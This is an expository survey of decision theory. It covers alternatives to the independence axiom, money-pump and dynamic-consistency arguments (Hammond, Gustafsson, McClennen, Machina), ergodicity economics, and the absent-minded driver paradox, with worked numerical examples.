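| Smooth preferences | Yes, for some scores | Any differentiable score |
| Betweenness | No | A utility function for each level of value; in weighted utility only u and w, and in Gul's theory only u and β |
| Rank-dependent utility | Yes if r is concave, as with the square root; no if r is convex, as with the square | u and r |
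| Quadratic utility | Yes, for some φ | φ |
| Cautious expected utility | Yes, but never if one component is a sure sum | The set of utility functions |

Every weaker axiom in the table leaves open at least as much as independence does, and usually more. Two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can both satisfy the rank-dependent axioms and still choose differently between A and B, because one has r(p) = p² and the other has r(p) = p. Experiments might reveal which function someone uses, but the axioms give no reason to choose one over the other.

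### Disappointment as part of the outcome

Someone who wants to keep independence can redescribe the outcomes of the Allais choices, as with the mother's coin toss. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz points out that a person who takes the riskier option and loses a nearly certain fortune not only gets nothing but also feels frustrated at her bad luck. She would be less frustrated to get nothing after choosing D, since she expected to get nothing anyway.

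The algebra then changes, because the 1% outcome of B is no longer the same as the losing outcome of C and D. Use the utilities 0, 1 and 1.15 again for an ordinary nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and let n be the utility of getting nothing after passing up a sure million. D still beats C, by 0.115 to 0.11. A beats B if 1 > 0.89 + 0.115 + 0.01n, which requires n to be below −0.5. So she can maximise expected utility and choose both A and D if the disappointment lowers her utility by more than half of what $1 million would add. If $5 million had utility 2 instead, the disappointment would have to lower her utility by more than nine times what $1 million would add, which is less plausible for a passing feeling.

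Gul's theory includes disappointment in the evaluation rule, while Schwarz's redescription includes it in the outcome, but both can produce the same choices. To tell them apart, suppose the agent will die before anyone draws the ticket, and the money will go to heirs who know nothing of the lottery. Then no one can feel disappointed. An agent that still chooses A and D cares about the risk itself, and a defender of independence would have to include something other than a feeling in the outcome.

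If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, the independence axiom doesn't constrain preferences over the original lotteries. For any score V, we can label each outcome with the lottery it came from, so that $1 million from A and $1 million from B count as different outcomes, and give every outcome of a lottery L the utility V(L). The expected utility of L is then p₁V(L) + p₂V(L) + …, which equals V(L) because the probabilities add up to 1. No two of the original lotteries now share an outcome, so independence no longer connects the choice between A and B with the choice between C and D.

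Such labels also undermine von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which independence was supposed to support. The theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that give one outcome for certain. But no lottery can give "nothing, after passing up a sure million for a 1% risk of nothing" for certain, because that outcome includes having had only a 1% risk of nothing. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to rank such a lottery.

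In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that two outcomes may be treated as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This allows disappointment, but not an arbitrary label, to distinguish outcomes, so independence again rules out some preferences. However, someone has to judge which differences it is rational to care about, and no axiom about the structure of preferences can do that. A defender of independence who accepts an aversion to disappointment or unfairness but rejects an aversion to risk as such is relying on such a judgement.

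## Whether an agent without independence can act consistently over time (1988 to 2026)

The rules in the last section score lotteries at a single moment, but many defenders of independence argue from cases where an agent chooses more than once. An agent that violates independence may plan one thing and prefer another when the time comes, and someone who knows its preferences may be able to profit from the change.

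Consider an agent that prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. This is the common-ratio effect again, with the chances multiplied by 2/3, so it violates independence. The weighted utility rule allows it. Let nothing, $1 million and $3 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2.8, and let nothing have weight 2 while the prizes have weight 1. The four lotteries then score:

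- $1 million for certain: 1.
- A coin toss for $3 million: 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93.
- A 2/3 chance of $1 million: 0.5.
- A 1/3 chance of $3 million: 0.56.

### Hammond's theorem

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds in stages. At some points, called decision nodes, the agent chooses a branch. At others, called chance nodes, a random event with known probabilities selects one. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence from four premises about how an agent behaves in such trees:

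- All finite trees: the agent has a rule for choosing in every finite decision tree, including trees it will never face.
- Positive chances: every branch at a chance node has a probability above 0.
- Tree consequentialism: a choice depends only on what can still happen from that point, so the agent chooses the same way in a subtree wherever it is embedded.
- Equivalence: if two trees make the same lotteries available, the agent ends up with the same lotteries in both.

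Hammond himself used the word "consequentialism" for the equivalence premise, while later writers mostly use it for the condition on subtrees.

Equivalence and tree consequentialism together imply independence. The proof compares two trees built from any lotteries L, M and N. In the late-choice tree, a chance event comes first. With probability p the agent then chooses between L and M, and otherwise it gets N. In the early-choice tree, the agent chooses at once between pL + (1−p)N and pM + (1−p)N. Both trees make the same two lotteries available, so by equivalence the agent takes L in the late-choice tree exactly when it takes pL + (1−p)N in the early-choice tree. By tree consequentialism, it takes L in the late-choice tree exactly when it would take L in a plain choice between L and M. It therefore prefers L to M exactly when it prefers pL + (1−p)N to pM + (1−p)N, which is the independence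 axiom.

The agent described above cannot satisfy both premises. Let L be the sure million, M the coin toss and N nothing, with p = 2/3. In a plain choice between L and M, the agent takes the million, and in the early-choice tree it takes the 1/3 chance of $3 million. In the late-choice tree, taking the million violates equivalence, and taking the coin toss violates tree consequentialism.

The premise of positive chances rules out p = 0, which would make both mixtures N and absurdly require the agent to find every L and M equally good. Hammond also derived completeness and transitivity from his premises. If continuity is added, the agent must maximise expected utility.

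The premise about all finite trees is stronger than it looks, because an agent that made every choice of its life before any chance event would never meet the late-choice tree and so would not be forced to obey independence. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, keeps this unrestricted domain of trees. The premise is a reasonable idealisation for real agents, who constantly choose after learning how some chance event turned out.

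### A money pump

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating Hammond's premises harms the agent, which his theorem does not show. In a money pump, an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

Suppose the agent owns a ticket for a draw. The ticket has a 2/3 chance of leading to a coin toss that pays $3 million on heads, so the agent's overall chance of $3 million is 1/3. A trader announces two offers. Before the draw, the agent may pay the trader $10,000 to go away. If the agent refuses and the draw succeeds, the trader will offer it $1 million in exchange for the coin toss.

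The agent works backwards. If it reaches the second offer, it will accept, because the sure million scores 1 and the toss scores 0.93. Refusing the first offer therefore gives it a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which scores 0.5. Paying leaves it with the original ticket less $10,000, which scores 0.55 if the fee lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.01. So the agent pays, and whatever happens in the draw and the toss, it ends up $10,000 poorer than if it had refused both offers.

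The simplest money pumps work only on what *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a myopic agent, which treats each trade as if it were the last. An agent that looks ahead can avoid them, but that doesn't help here, because the agent pays to prevent a trade it foresees its later self making.

The scheme comes from Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, who sets out what one has to accept for it to show that the preferences are irrational:

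- What it is rational to choose at a node depends only on the part of the tree still ahead. This is tree consequentialism again.
- A rational agent uses backward induction, working out its last choices first and its earlier choices in the light of them.
- A rational agent that knows which problem it faces does not pay for what it could have kept for free.
- An agent that prefers one prospect to another would still prefer it after some small worsening. This guarantees that the trader can find a fee the agent will pay.
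- The situation is possible, and preferences that would lead an agent into irrational behaviour in a possible situation are irrational even if the situation never arises.

Philosophers have long worried that backward induction assumes an agent would remain rational even after doing something irrational. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this worry by using problems in which backward induction has the agent end the problem at its first choice. The trader's scheme is one of these problems. If refusing the first offer were rational, the agent could reach the second offer without having done anything irrational, and it would then take the million. But that would make refusing worth only 0.5, against 0.55 for paying, so refusing is not rational.

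This pump requires a strict reversal, in which the agent prefers L to M but prefers the mixture containing M to the one containing L. An agent might instead prefer L to M and find the two mixtures equally good. Gustafsson handles this case by making L slightly worse, but still better than M. The agent then prefers the mixture containing M to the one containing the worsened L, which is a strict reversal. This step assumes that preferences are transitive and that worsening one possible outcome makes the whole lottery worse.

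Allais's own choices need another scheme. Someone who chooses A and D might find $1 million exactly as good as a 10/11 chance of $5 million, in which case no strict preference reverses. So let a fair coin decide between Allais's lotteries, with heads giving the agent C and tails giving it B. The trader will offer to replace C with D after heads, or B with A after tails, for $2 in either case. An agent with the Allais preferences accepts whichever offer it gets. But an even chance of D or A gives the same overall odds as an even chance of C or B:

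| Prize | C on heads, B on tails | D on heads, A on tails |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 million | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing | 45% | 45% |

The trades therefore cost $2 and leave the odds unchanged. Foreseeing this, the agent will pay $1 before the toss to call them off, though it could have kept its original gamble without paying anything. The scheme also relies on the premise that, with the same odds, it is better to be $1 poorer than $2 poorer. Gustafsson points out that Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

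### Refusing free information

The reversal also gives the agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose it must choose between the sure million and the coin toss, but will receive its choice only if the draw succeeds. If it has to choose before the draw, it chooses the toss, and its prospect scores 0.56. If it hears the result before choosing, it will choose the million if the draw succeeds, and that prospect, judged before the draw, scores only 0.5. It should therefore refuse to hear the result, and would even pay a little to avoid hearing it. An expected utility maximiser never needs to do this, because hearing the result would not change which option it prefers.

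Wakker argued in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) that every violation of independence leads to some situation like this. Howard Sobel replied in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"* (1989) that Wakker's argument addresses a particular set-up that assumes Reduction, the principle that only a gamble's overall odds matter. Some theories without independence reject Reduction.

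This agent refuses the information because it does not trust itself to use it as it would now wish. It has none of the other good reasons people sometimes have for avoiding information, such as not wanting to know how a film ends. Refusing is sensible for an agent that will decide afresh after the draw, but an agent that could keep to its plan would have no reason to avoid knowing the result.

Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, considers agents who have no choices left to make. Experiments suggest that people are more averse to a risk when they learn its result gradually, and Dillenberger connects this to the Allais pattern. In his model, agents always prefer to learn everything at once if and only if their preferences over ordinary lotteries satisfy negative certainty independence, the axiom behind cautious expected utility.

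### Branches that did not happen

An agent that violates independence must reject some step of Hammond's argument. *Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria 2016) divides the argument into three conditions: tree consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and reduction. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to choose tomorrow what it would choose today if it had to make tomorrow's choice now. Reduction requires the agent to value a plan only by the overall lottery the plan leads to.

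In 1989 Mark Machina argued that agents without independence should give up tree consequentialism. He held that a risk an agent has taken still counts after it has turned out well. After the draw succeeds, the agent should still compare a 2/3 chance of $1 million with a 1/3 chance of $3 million, including the branch in which the draw failed. Its preference is the same as before the draw, so it turns down the million and has no reason to pay the trader to go away.

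The mother in Machina's example illustrates the idea. She tosses a coin to decide whether Abbie or Ben gets a treat, and Abbie wins. If she considered only what could still happen, she would again prefer a toss to giving the treat to either child, and she would never stop tossing. Instead, she gives the treat to Abbie because Ben has had his chance.

Gustafsson replies by counting the fair toss as part of the outcome, so that the mother's preference depends only on the outcomes still possible. A similar difference between outcomes is harder to find in the trader's scheme, because an agent that takes the million after a successful draw treats no one unfairly, and the failed branch no longer affects what could happen to the agent.

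Machina's view also faces the problem of where the tree begins. If risks that never materialized still count, an agent may have to take into account every risk it has ever run. Two people with the same wealth, tastes and options could then have reason to choose differently because one of them survived a dangerous operation at age six. Defenders of the view must either find a principled starting point for the tree or accept such results.

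### Carrying out the best plan

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), also lets the agent turn down the million. A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start and then follows the one that scores highest. Refusing both offers scores 0.56, paying scores 0.55, and refusing the first offer but accepting the second scores 0.5, so the agent refuses both.

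*Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that no one can exploit a resolute chooser, and there is a short proof for finite trees. A complete plan specifies a choice at every decision node, so it leads to a definite outcome once all chance events are settled. One plan dominates another if its outcome is at least as good however chance turns out, and better in at least one case. A finite tree has finitely many plans, and dominance cannot form a cycle if the agent's ranking of outcomes is transitive, so at least one plan is undominated. Suppose the agent picks an undominated plan and carries it out. A sure loss would mean that another available plan would have given a better outcome however chance turned out. That plan would dominate the chosen one, so the agent cannot suffer a sure loss.

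The proof does not use independence. It applies to any rule that never scores a dominated plan highest, including all the weighted and rank-dependent examples so far. But it guarantees very little, since an undominated plan can still involve a terrible gamble.

The agent must also foresee the whole tree. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* suggests looking at the full tree before trading as the obvious way to avoid a money pump, but a trader can make unannounced offers. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a 2/3 chance of $1 million and pays to exchange it for the ticket with the draw and the coin toss. If the draw succeeds, the trader unexpectedly offers to exchange the toss for $1 million, again for a fee. An agent with no plan for this offer may accept, and will then have paid twice to get back what it started with. A resolute agent is protected from such surprises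 only if it plans for them. An expected utility maximiser, which satisfies independence, is safe even if it never looks ahead. Each trade it accepts raises its expected utility, so a series of trades cannot leave it worse off for certain as long as the offers themselves carry no information.

An infinite tree may have no undominated plan. Gustafsson discusses a trader who offers the agent more and more money in an endless series of trades, but takes it all back, along with an extra payment, if the agent accepts every trade. Stopping after any trade is worse than stopping one trade later, and never stopping is worst of all. This problem affects agents that satisfy independence as much as those that don't.

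Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice is that an agent that sticks to its plan after the draw has succeeded either acts against its preferences or has changed them. If it still prefers the million to the coin toss, the plan's benefits cannot justify taking the toss, because abandoning the plan would now serve its ends better. If it no longer prefers the million, it has changed its preferences to escape the trader, which suggests that something was wrong with the original ones. Gustafsson adds that an agent able to change its preferences by adopting a plan has an option that was not in the tree. If using this option would leave the agent sufficiently worse off, it will not use it and will face the same scheme as before.

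A resolute agent might instead value keeping to its plans. Taking the toss and keeping to the plan would then be a better outcome than taking the million and abandoning the plan. Gustafsson questions why the agent should care about this after the draw. He argues that its reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and that having adopted it is not a further reason. He makes a similar objection to agents that dislike having been exploited, since the money they could have saved is by then a sunk cost.

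*On The Independence Axiom* defends resolute choice, and in the comments Elliott Thornley raised Gustafsson's dilemma against it. The author answered that the agent's preference concerns the whole course of events and is the same at every node, so the agent neither acts against it nor changes it. This escapes the dilemma, but only by adopting Machina's position. An agent with such a preference does not want the million after the draw, because it still takes into account the branch that did not happen. Gustafsson's objection still applies to an agent that stops considering that branch and has to override its preference for the million. The dispute is therefore about whether it is reasonable to care about branches that can no longer happen.

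### Predicting one's later choices

Following an idea of the economist Robert Strotz, a sophisticated agent accepts that it will choose afresh at each node. It predicts its later choices and picks the best first step given them. It therefore keeps tree consequentialism but may violate dynamic consistency.

The agent that paid the trader $10,000 was sophisticated. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated agents could not be money-pumped. Thornley pointed out that they can be, by the usual definition, because they sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, and the author accepted the correction. A sophisticated agent is not surprised by its own later choices, and paying is its best option if it will accept the million later, but it cannot follow the plan it ranks highest.

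Theorists often describe such an agent as a series of selves playing a game against one another. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, characterised the method completely without this description, using only assumptions about how a single agent ranks decision trees at the start. The result also covers agents that do not assign precise probabilities to events.

In 2025 the philosophers Richard Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek examined decision rules that an agent would reject in favour of another if it used them to choose which rule to follow. Weighted utility is such a rule in the example if the agent has to choose afresh after the draw. Suppose the agent can decide before the draw which rule its later self will use. A later self that uses weighted utility will take the million, for an overall score of 0.5. If it uses expected utility with the same utilities,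 the coin toss is worth 1.4 and the million 1, so it will take the toss, for an overall score of 0.56. So the agent should, by its own rule, want to become an expected utility maximiser.

An agent that already maximises expected utility would not change the rule. Neither would a resolute agent that applies weighted utility to whole plans, since it already gets the 0.56. The conflict in this example therefore comes from combining weighted utility with choosing afresh after the draw, and does not count against using weighted utility to score whole plans.

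### Caring about when uncertainty ends

Faria keeps dynamic consistency and tree consequentialism but gives up Reduction. She uses David Kreps and Evan Porteus's 1978 model, in which an agent may care about when it learns the outcome. For example, someone who wants to keep hoping for as long as possible may prefer to learn late.

The same approach removes the conflict in the trader's scheme if the agent scores the ticket in stages. The agent first gives the coin toss its own score of 0.93, then treats the draw as a 2/3 chance of a prize with utility 0.93 and weight 1. The ticket then scores about 0.47, while the plan to take the million scores 0.5, so the agent prefers the million both before and after the draw. It refuses to pay the trader, takes the million if the draw succeeds, and avoids a sure loss.

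However, the agent now gives a 1/3 chance of $3 million a score of 0.56 if one draw settles it and 0.47 if the same chance comes in two stages. It would pay to have the stages combined, even though this wouldn't change its chance of winning. If the stages are months apart, the agent might reasonably pay to avoid the suspense or, if it enjoyed hoping, to prolong it. These feelings are a much less plausible reason to pay if the draw and the toss happen within a second of each other. Faria herself recommends giving up Reduction only in some contexts.

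### Ergodicity economics

*On The Independence Axiom* cites ergodicity economics as a successful theory that violates independence. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators developed the theory, which concerns agents that make many bets in a row. Such an agent maximises the rate at which its wealth grows over time, rather than the average of one bet's possible results.

Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to whatever the agent stakes or takes away 40%. A stake grows by 5% on average. But if the agent stakes everything each time, one win and one loss multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and in the long run it will almost certainly lose nearly everything. If it stakes a quarter of its wealth, a win and a loss multiply its wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so its wealth grows by about 0.6% per round. This fraction gives the fastest long-run growth, and an agent that maximises the expected logarithm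 of its wealth would choose it too. If the bets instead add or subtract fixed sums regardless of the agent's wealth, long-run growth depends only on the average gain, so an agent that maximises growth ranks bets by their average payout.

The post argues that this violates independence. An agent choosing between two gambles might use the logarithm if the part that both prospects share consists of proportional bets, and plain averages if it consists of fixed bets. Its preference between the gambles could then reverse when only the shared part changes.

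Several commenters disagreed in 2026. One argued that the agent maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth and therefore satisfies independence. Its bets vary between environments because its situation changes, while its preferences stay the same. When fixed bets are small compared with wealth, the logarithm is almost a straight line, so this agent ranks them almost exactly by their average payout.

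The post's author replied that the theory prescribes plain averages for all fixed bets, including large ones. The two rules disagree about large bets. Suppose an agent with $100 can take an even chance of gaining $70 or losing $60. The average gain is $5, so an agent that maximises the plain average takes the bet. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth refuses it, because 170 × 40 is less than 100 × 100. The commenter answered that risking ruin in this way is not best for an agent's long-run growth.

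Within either environment, the agent maximises the expected value of a fixed function, so it satisfies independence. Across environments, it may rank the same two lotteries over wealth differently, as this bet shows. This difference alone does not violate independence, which applies to a single ranking of lotteries, because the agent's preferences depend on the environment as well as on wealth. Deriving a violation would require knowing how the theory scores a gamble that leads to proportional bets if a coin lands heads and to fixed bets if it lands tails. One commenter asked how the agent should choose while it does not know which kind of bet it will face later. Another argued that the theory cannot compare the two kinds, which would violate completeness instead.

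The proportional bets don't require resolute choice either, because the agent never has to resist a later preference. The logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of initial wealth plus one term for each round, so the best fraction to stake is the same whether the agent chooses it in advance or afresh each round. Another commenter asked for a case in which choosing afresh would depart from the original plan. Without such a case, ergodicity economics does not show how an agent can do well while giving up tree consequentialism.

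### Whether arguments for utility assume updating

*On The Independence Axiom* also quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation went differently. He concluded that the whole concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake.

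The claim is accurate for Hammond's theorem and Gustafsson's money pumps, which both require tree consequentialism. It also holds for Benja Fallenstein's argument in *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility* (2012), which at first seems to avoid the issue. Fallenstein imagined a perfect reasoner that selects one complete plan covering every situation it could face. She defended independence by arguing that a plan that would look better after one experimental result and no worse after the other should already look better before the experiment. But this assumes that the reasoner can judge how good the plan looks after one result without considering what it would have led to after the other.

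Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by contrast, includes no observations. It takes independence as an axiom, which people usually accept on the grounds that only one branch of a lottery becomes real. This reasoning is close to Garrabrant's assumption, but it concerns how to value a gamble in advance and does not require the agent to stop caring about any branch later.

His conclusion also goes further than his premise supports. An agent can keep caring about branches it did not observe and still maximise expected utility if it scores whole policies. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $1, and on tails it gives the agent $10 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. For an agent that values money linearly, the policy of paying is worth an average of $4.50 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After seeing heads, an agent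 that cares only about what can still happen will refuse, but one that still counts the tails branch will pay, and its ranking of lotteries satisfies independence throughout. As one commenter on the post noted, updateless decision theory scores policies rather than acts, but its original version still used expected utility.

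## The absent-minded driver (1997)

In the predictor's coin game, an expected utility maximiser may want to abandon its plan after seeing heads. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a problem without a predictor in which the agent still seems to want a different plan as soon as it starts carrying out the old one.

A man in a bar is planning his drive along a highway. He needs to take the second exit to get home. The first leads to a disastrous area, and if he drives past both he will have to sleep at a motel. Home has a utility of 4, the motel 1 and the disastrous area 0. The exits look alike to him, and he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this in the bar.

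Game theorists describe such problems using information sets, which are groups of decision nodes that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent has perfect recall if it always remembers which information sets it has passed through and what it did there. Battigalli (1997) notes that most of the theory of games played in stages assumes perfect recall and treats it as part of rationality. An agent with imperfect recall may have forgotten, for example, how a coin landed or which act it chose. The driver's case is stranger because a single trip can pass through the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, though it need not involve a bad memory. The same problem can arise in an organisation whose many agents share its aims, follow the same instructions and act at different times, a case the mathematician John Isbell studied in 1957.

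### The best plan in the bar

The driver cannot plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, because he has to use the same rule at both. If he plans to exit, he ends up in the disastrous area and gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1.

He does better if he randomises afresh at each exit. Let p be the chance that he continues. He takes the first exit with probability 1−p, gets home with probability p(1−p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected utility is

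(1−p) × 0 + p(1−p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and its value is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

| Policy | Chance of disastrous area | Chance of home | Chance of motel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One fair coin toss for the whole trip | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
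| A fair coin toss at each exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at each exit | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

Under shared randomisation, the driver tosses a coin once for the whole trip, so he does the same thing at both exits and never gets home. Independent randomisation means he tosses a new coin at each exit, and the two results may differ.

### Reconsidering at an exit

Suppose first that the driver has no coin and plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he knows that his plan takes him past both, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. Leaving the highway now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the motel is worth. But if he exits here for this reason, he would also have taken the first exit. So he must be at the first exit, and should continue. His reasoning has led him from continuing to exiting and back again, even though he knew in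 the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

Randomising does not obviously help. If he continues with probability 2/3, then in 300 trips he will reach the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times. On reaching an exit, he should therefore give probability 3/5 to its being the first. Suppose he holds this belief fixed and chooses a new p for this exit and any later one. From the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². From the second it is worth 4(1−p) + p = 4 − 3p. The expected value is

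3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if the driver keeps to his plan. He now seems to have a reason to exit more often than he intended.

Acting on this reason would leave him worse off. A driver who reasons this way does so at every exit, so he continues with probability 1/3 from the start, and his expected payoff is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as if he always continued. His belief would also be out of date, since with p = 1/3 the probability of being at the first exit is 3/4. Re-optimising with the new belief gives p = 1/2, and repeating the process gives 5/12. The revisions converge to p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this is the only plan he would not want to revise in this way, but its expected payoff, judged from the bar, is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

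The driver might instead let his belief change along with p. A commenter on the forum post *the absent minded driver* calculated that the probability of being at the first exit is then 1/(1+p), so the expected value on arrival is (8p − 6p²)/(1+p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The commenter attributes the discrepancy to the formula counting trips that reach both exits twice. It gives the average payoff per visit to an exit, while the driver wants the highest average per trip. Continuing with probability 0.53 yields about 1.67 per visit and 1.28 per trip, while the original plan yields 1.60 per visit and 1.33 per trip.

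Piccione and Rubinstein also considered another way of forming beliefs, which divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits the driver reaches on it. With p = 2/3, the probability of being at the first exit is then 2/3 instead of 3/5. Re-optimising gives p = 5/12, which still conflicts with the plan. They did not decide between the two methods, but they found a bet that exploits an agent who uses the second. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent faces one decision or two that it cannot tell apart, as in Sleeping Beauty. Under the second method, the agent believes with probability 1/2 that it faces only one decision, which is Lewis's answer. It will then accept a bet that pays $1.10 if it faces only one decision and costs $1 otherwise. If it is offered the bet at every decision, it is equally likely to win $1.10 or lose $2 in total. An agent with the same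 belief would refuse the bet if it counted both losses, so the belief is not the only cause of the problem.

### Controlling only the present act

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver weighs different considerations in the bar and at an exit, but that these considerations do not conflict. At an exit he determines only what he does there, although he knows that the same reasoning applies at the other exit. The test of a plan is therefore whether he is willing to carry it out at the exit where he is, given that he carries it out at the other.

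Take the plan to continue with probability 2/3, with the matching belief of 3/5 in the first exit. The driver's two options at an exit are:

- Exit: he gets 0 if this is the first exit and 4 if it is the second, so the expected value is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continue: if this is the first exit, he will next go home with probability 1/3 or on to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If it is the second exit, he gets 1. The expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

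He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. For any p, the advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1+p), and the numerator is the slope of the value curve as calculated in the bar. The slope is zero at the top of the curve, so neither act has an advantage there. This result depends on how the driver forms his belief. If he gave the first exit a probability of 2/3, exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would drop the plan and continue for certain.

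Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, that an ex ante optimal policy always passes this test if the agent forms beliefs by counting visits. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the result to many problems with predictors.

The converse is false, because the test considers a change at only one exit at a time. A puzzle that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern raised can be turned into an example. The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he reaches an exit, though he always knew he would reach one. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that an absent-minded agent's probabilities may change without new information. Suppose that someone at each exit offers the driver 1.5 to end the trip there. If he plans to refuse,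 he will expect 8/5 from refusing when he reaches an exit, so he will carry out the plan. But in the bar he values that plan at only 4/3, while a plan to accept would guarantee him 1.5.

The driver must also be able to randomise to pass the test. If he has to choose a fixed act, neither plan passes, although always continuing is clearly better than always exiting. If he plans to continue, he will prefer to exit. If he plans to exit, he will be sure that he is at the first exit, and will prefer to continue and exit at the next one. *The absent minded driver* raises both difficulties and asks why the driver should not just remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. This is updateless choice, which requires no belief about which exit he has reached.

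### The driver as two agents

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, blamed the way the problem is set up. He argued that theorists can and should describe decision problems so that no path passes through the same information set twice. In his version the driver becomes two agents, either of whom is equally likely to face the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If one continues with probability p and the other with probability q, their expected payoff is

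1/2 × p(4 − 3q) + 1/2 × q(4 − 3p) = 2p + 2q − 3pq.

For a fixed q, each unit increase in p adds 2 − 3q. The first agent should therefore continue if q is below 2/3 and exit if q is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, both choices are equally good. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is p = q = 2/3, which matches the driver's best plan.

There is also an equilibrium in which one agent always continues and the other always exits. They get 4 if the agent who continues faces the first exit and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, object that the real driver cannot achieve this. Gilboa's game yields the right answer only if the agents are required to act alike, which the original problem already guaranteed by making the exits indistinguishable. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, observes that Gilboa and Aumann's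 group make essentially the same argument, and he doubts that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation.

### Piccione and Rubinstein's answer

Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with Lipman. They accepted that the paradox disappears under specific assumptions about what the driver controls, but saw no compelling reason to adopt any one set of them. Aumann's group had argued that the driver would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control what he does at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein asked in reply what mysterious process could convince the driver that changing his mind now is no evidence that he will change it again in identical circumstances.

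Causal and evidential decision theorists have the same dispute about copies. Aumann's group hold the driver's act at the other exit fixed because his present act has no causal effect on it, at least if he follows a rule he has already settled on. But re-optimising p for both exits with a fixed belief of 3/5 is inconsistent as an evidential calculation, because the driver treats his choice as evidence about the next exit and ignores what it implies about the previous one.

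In another example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a computer program calculates the rational policy each time the driver reaches an exit. It then asks him to type Y to follow that policy, or N to replace the program with one that always continues with some other stated probability. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, the alternative is 1/3, and the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier exit. He then calculates an expected utility of 1.8 for typing N and 1.6 for typing Y, so he should type N by that measure. Only a program that continues with probability 4/9 would never give him a reason to type N. These calculations depend on the driver's belief about his earlier answer, which the example doesn't justify. If he types N whenever he sees this offer, he also types it at the first exit, and the expected utility of his trip is 1.

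Other replies restricted when or how the driver can reconsider. Halpern proposed that the driver reviews his plan only when he first reaches the information set. He then knows he is at the first exit, and the plan remains optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein found this arbitrary and asked why the driver should infer that he is at the first exit from wanting to change his plan, but infer nothing from wanting to keep it.

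Battigalli let an agent change its present act, but not its acts at later information sets that the original plan might reach. This restriction also matters for agents who are forgetful without being absent-minded. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and can stop, for a payoff of 2 after heads or 1 after tails. If it goes on, it forgets the result and has to guess it, getting 3 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails and guess tails, for an average payoff of 2.5. But after seeing heads, the agent would rather go on and guess heads, for a payoff of 3. Battigalli asks how it could arrange this, when its later self cannot tell that the plan has changed.

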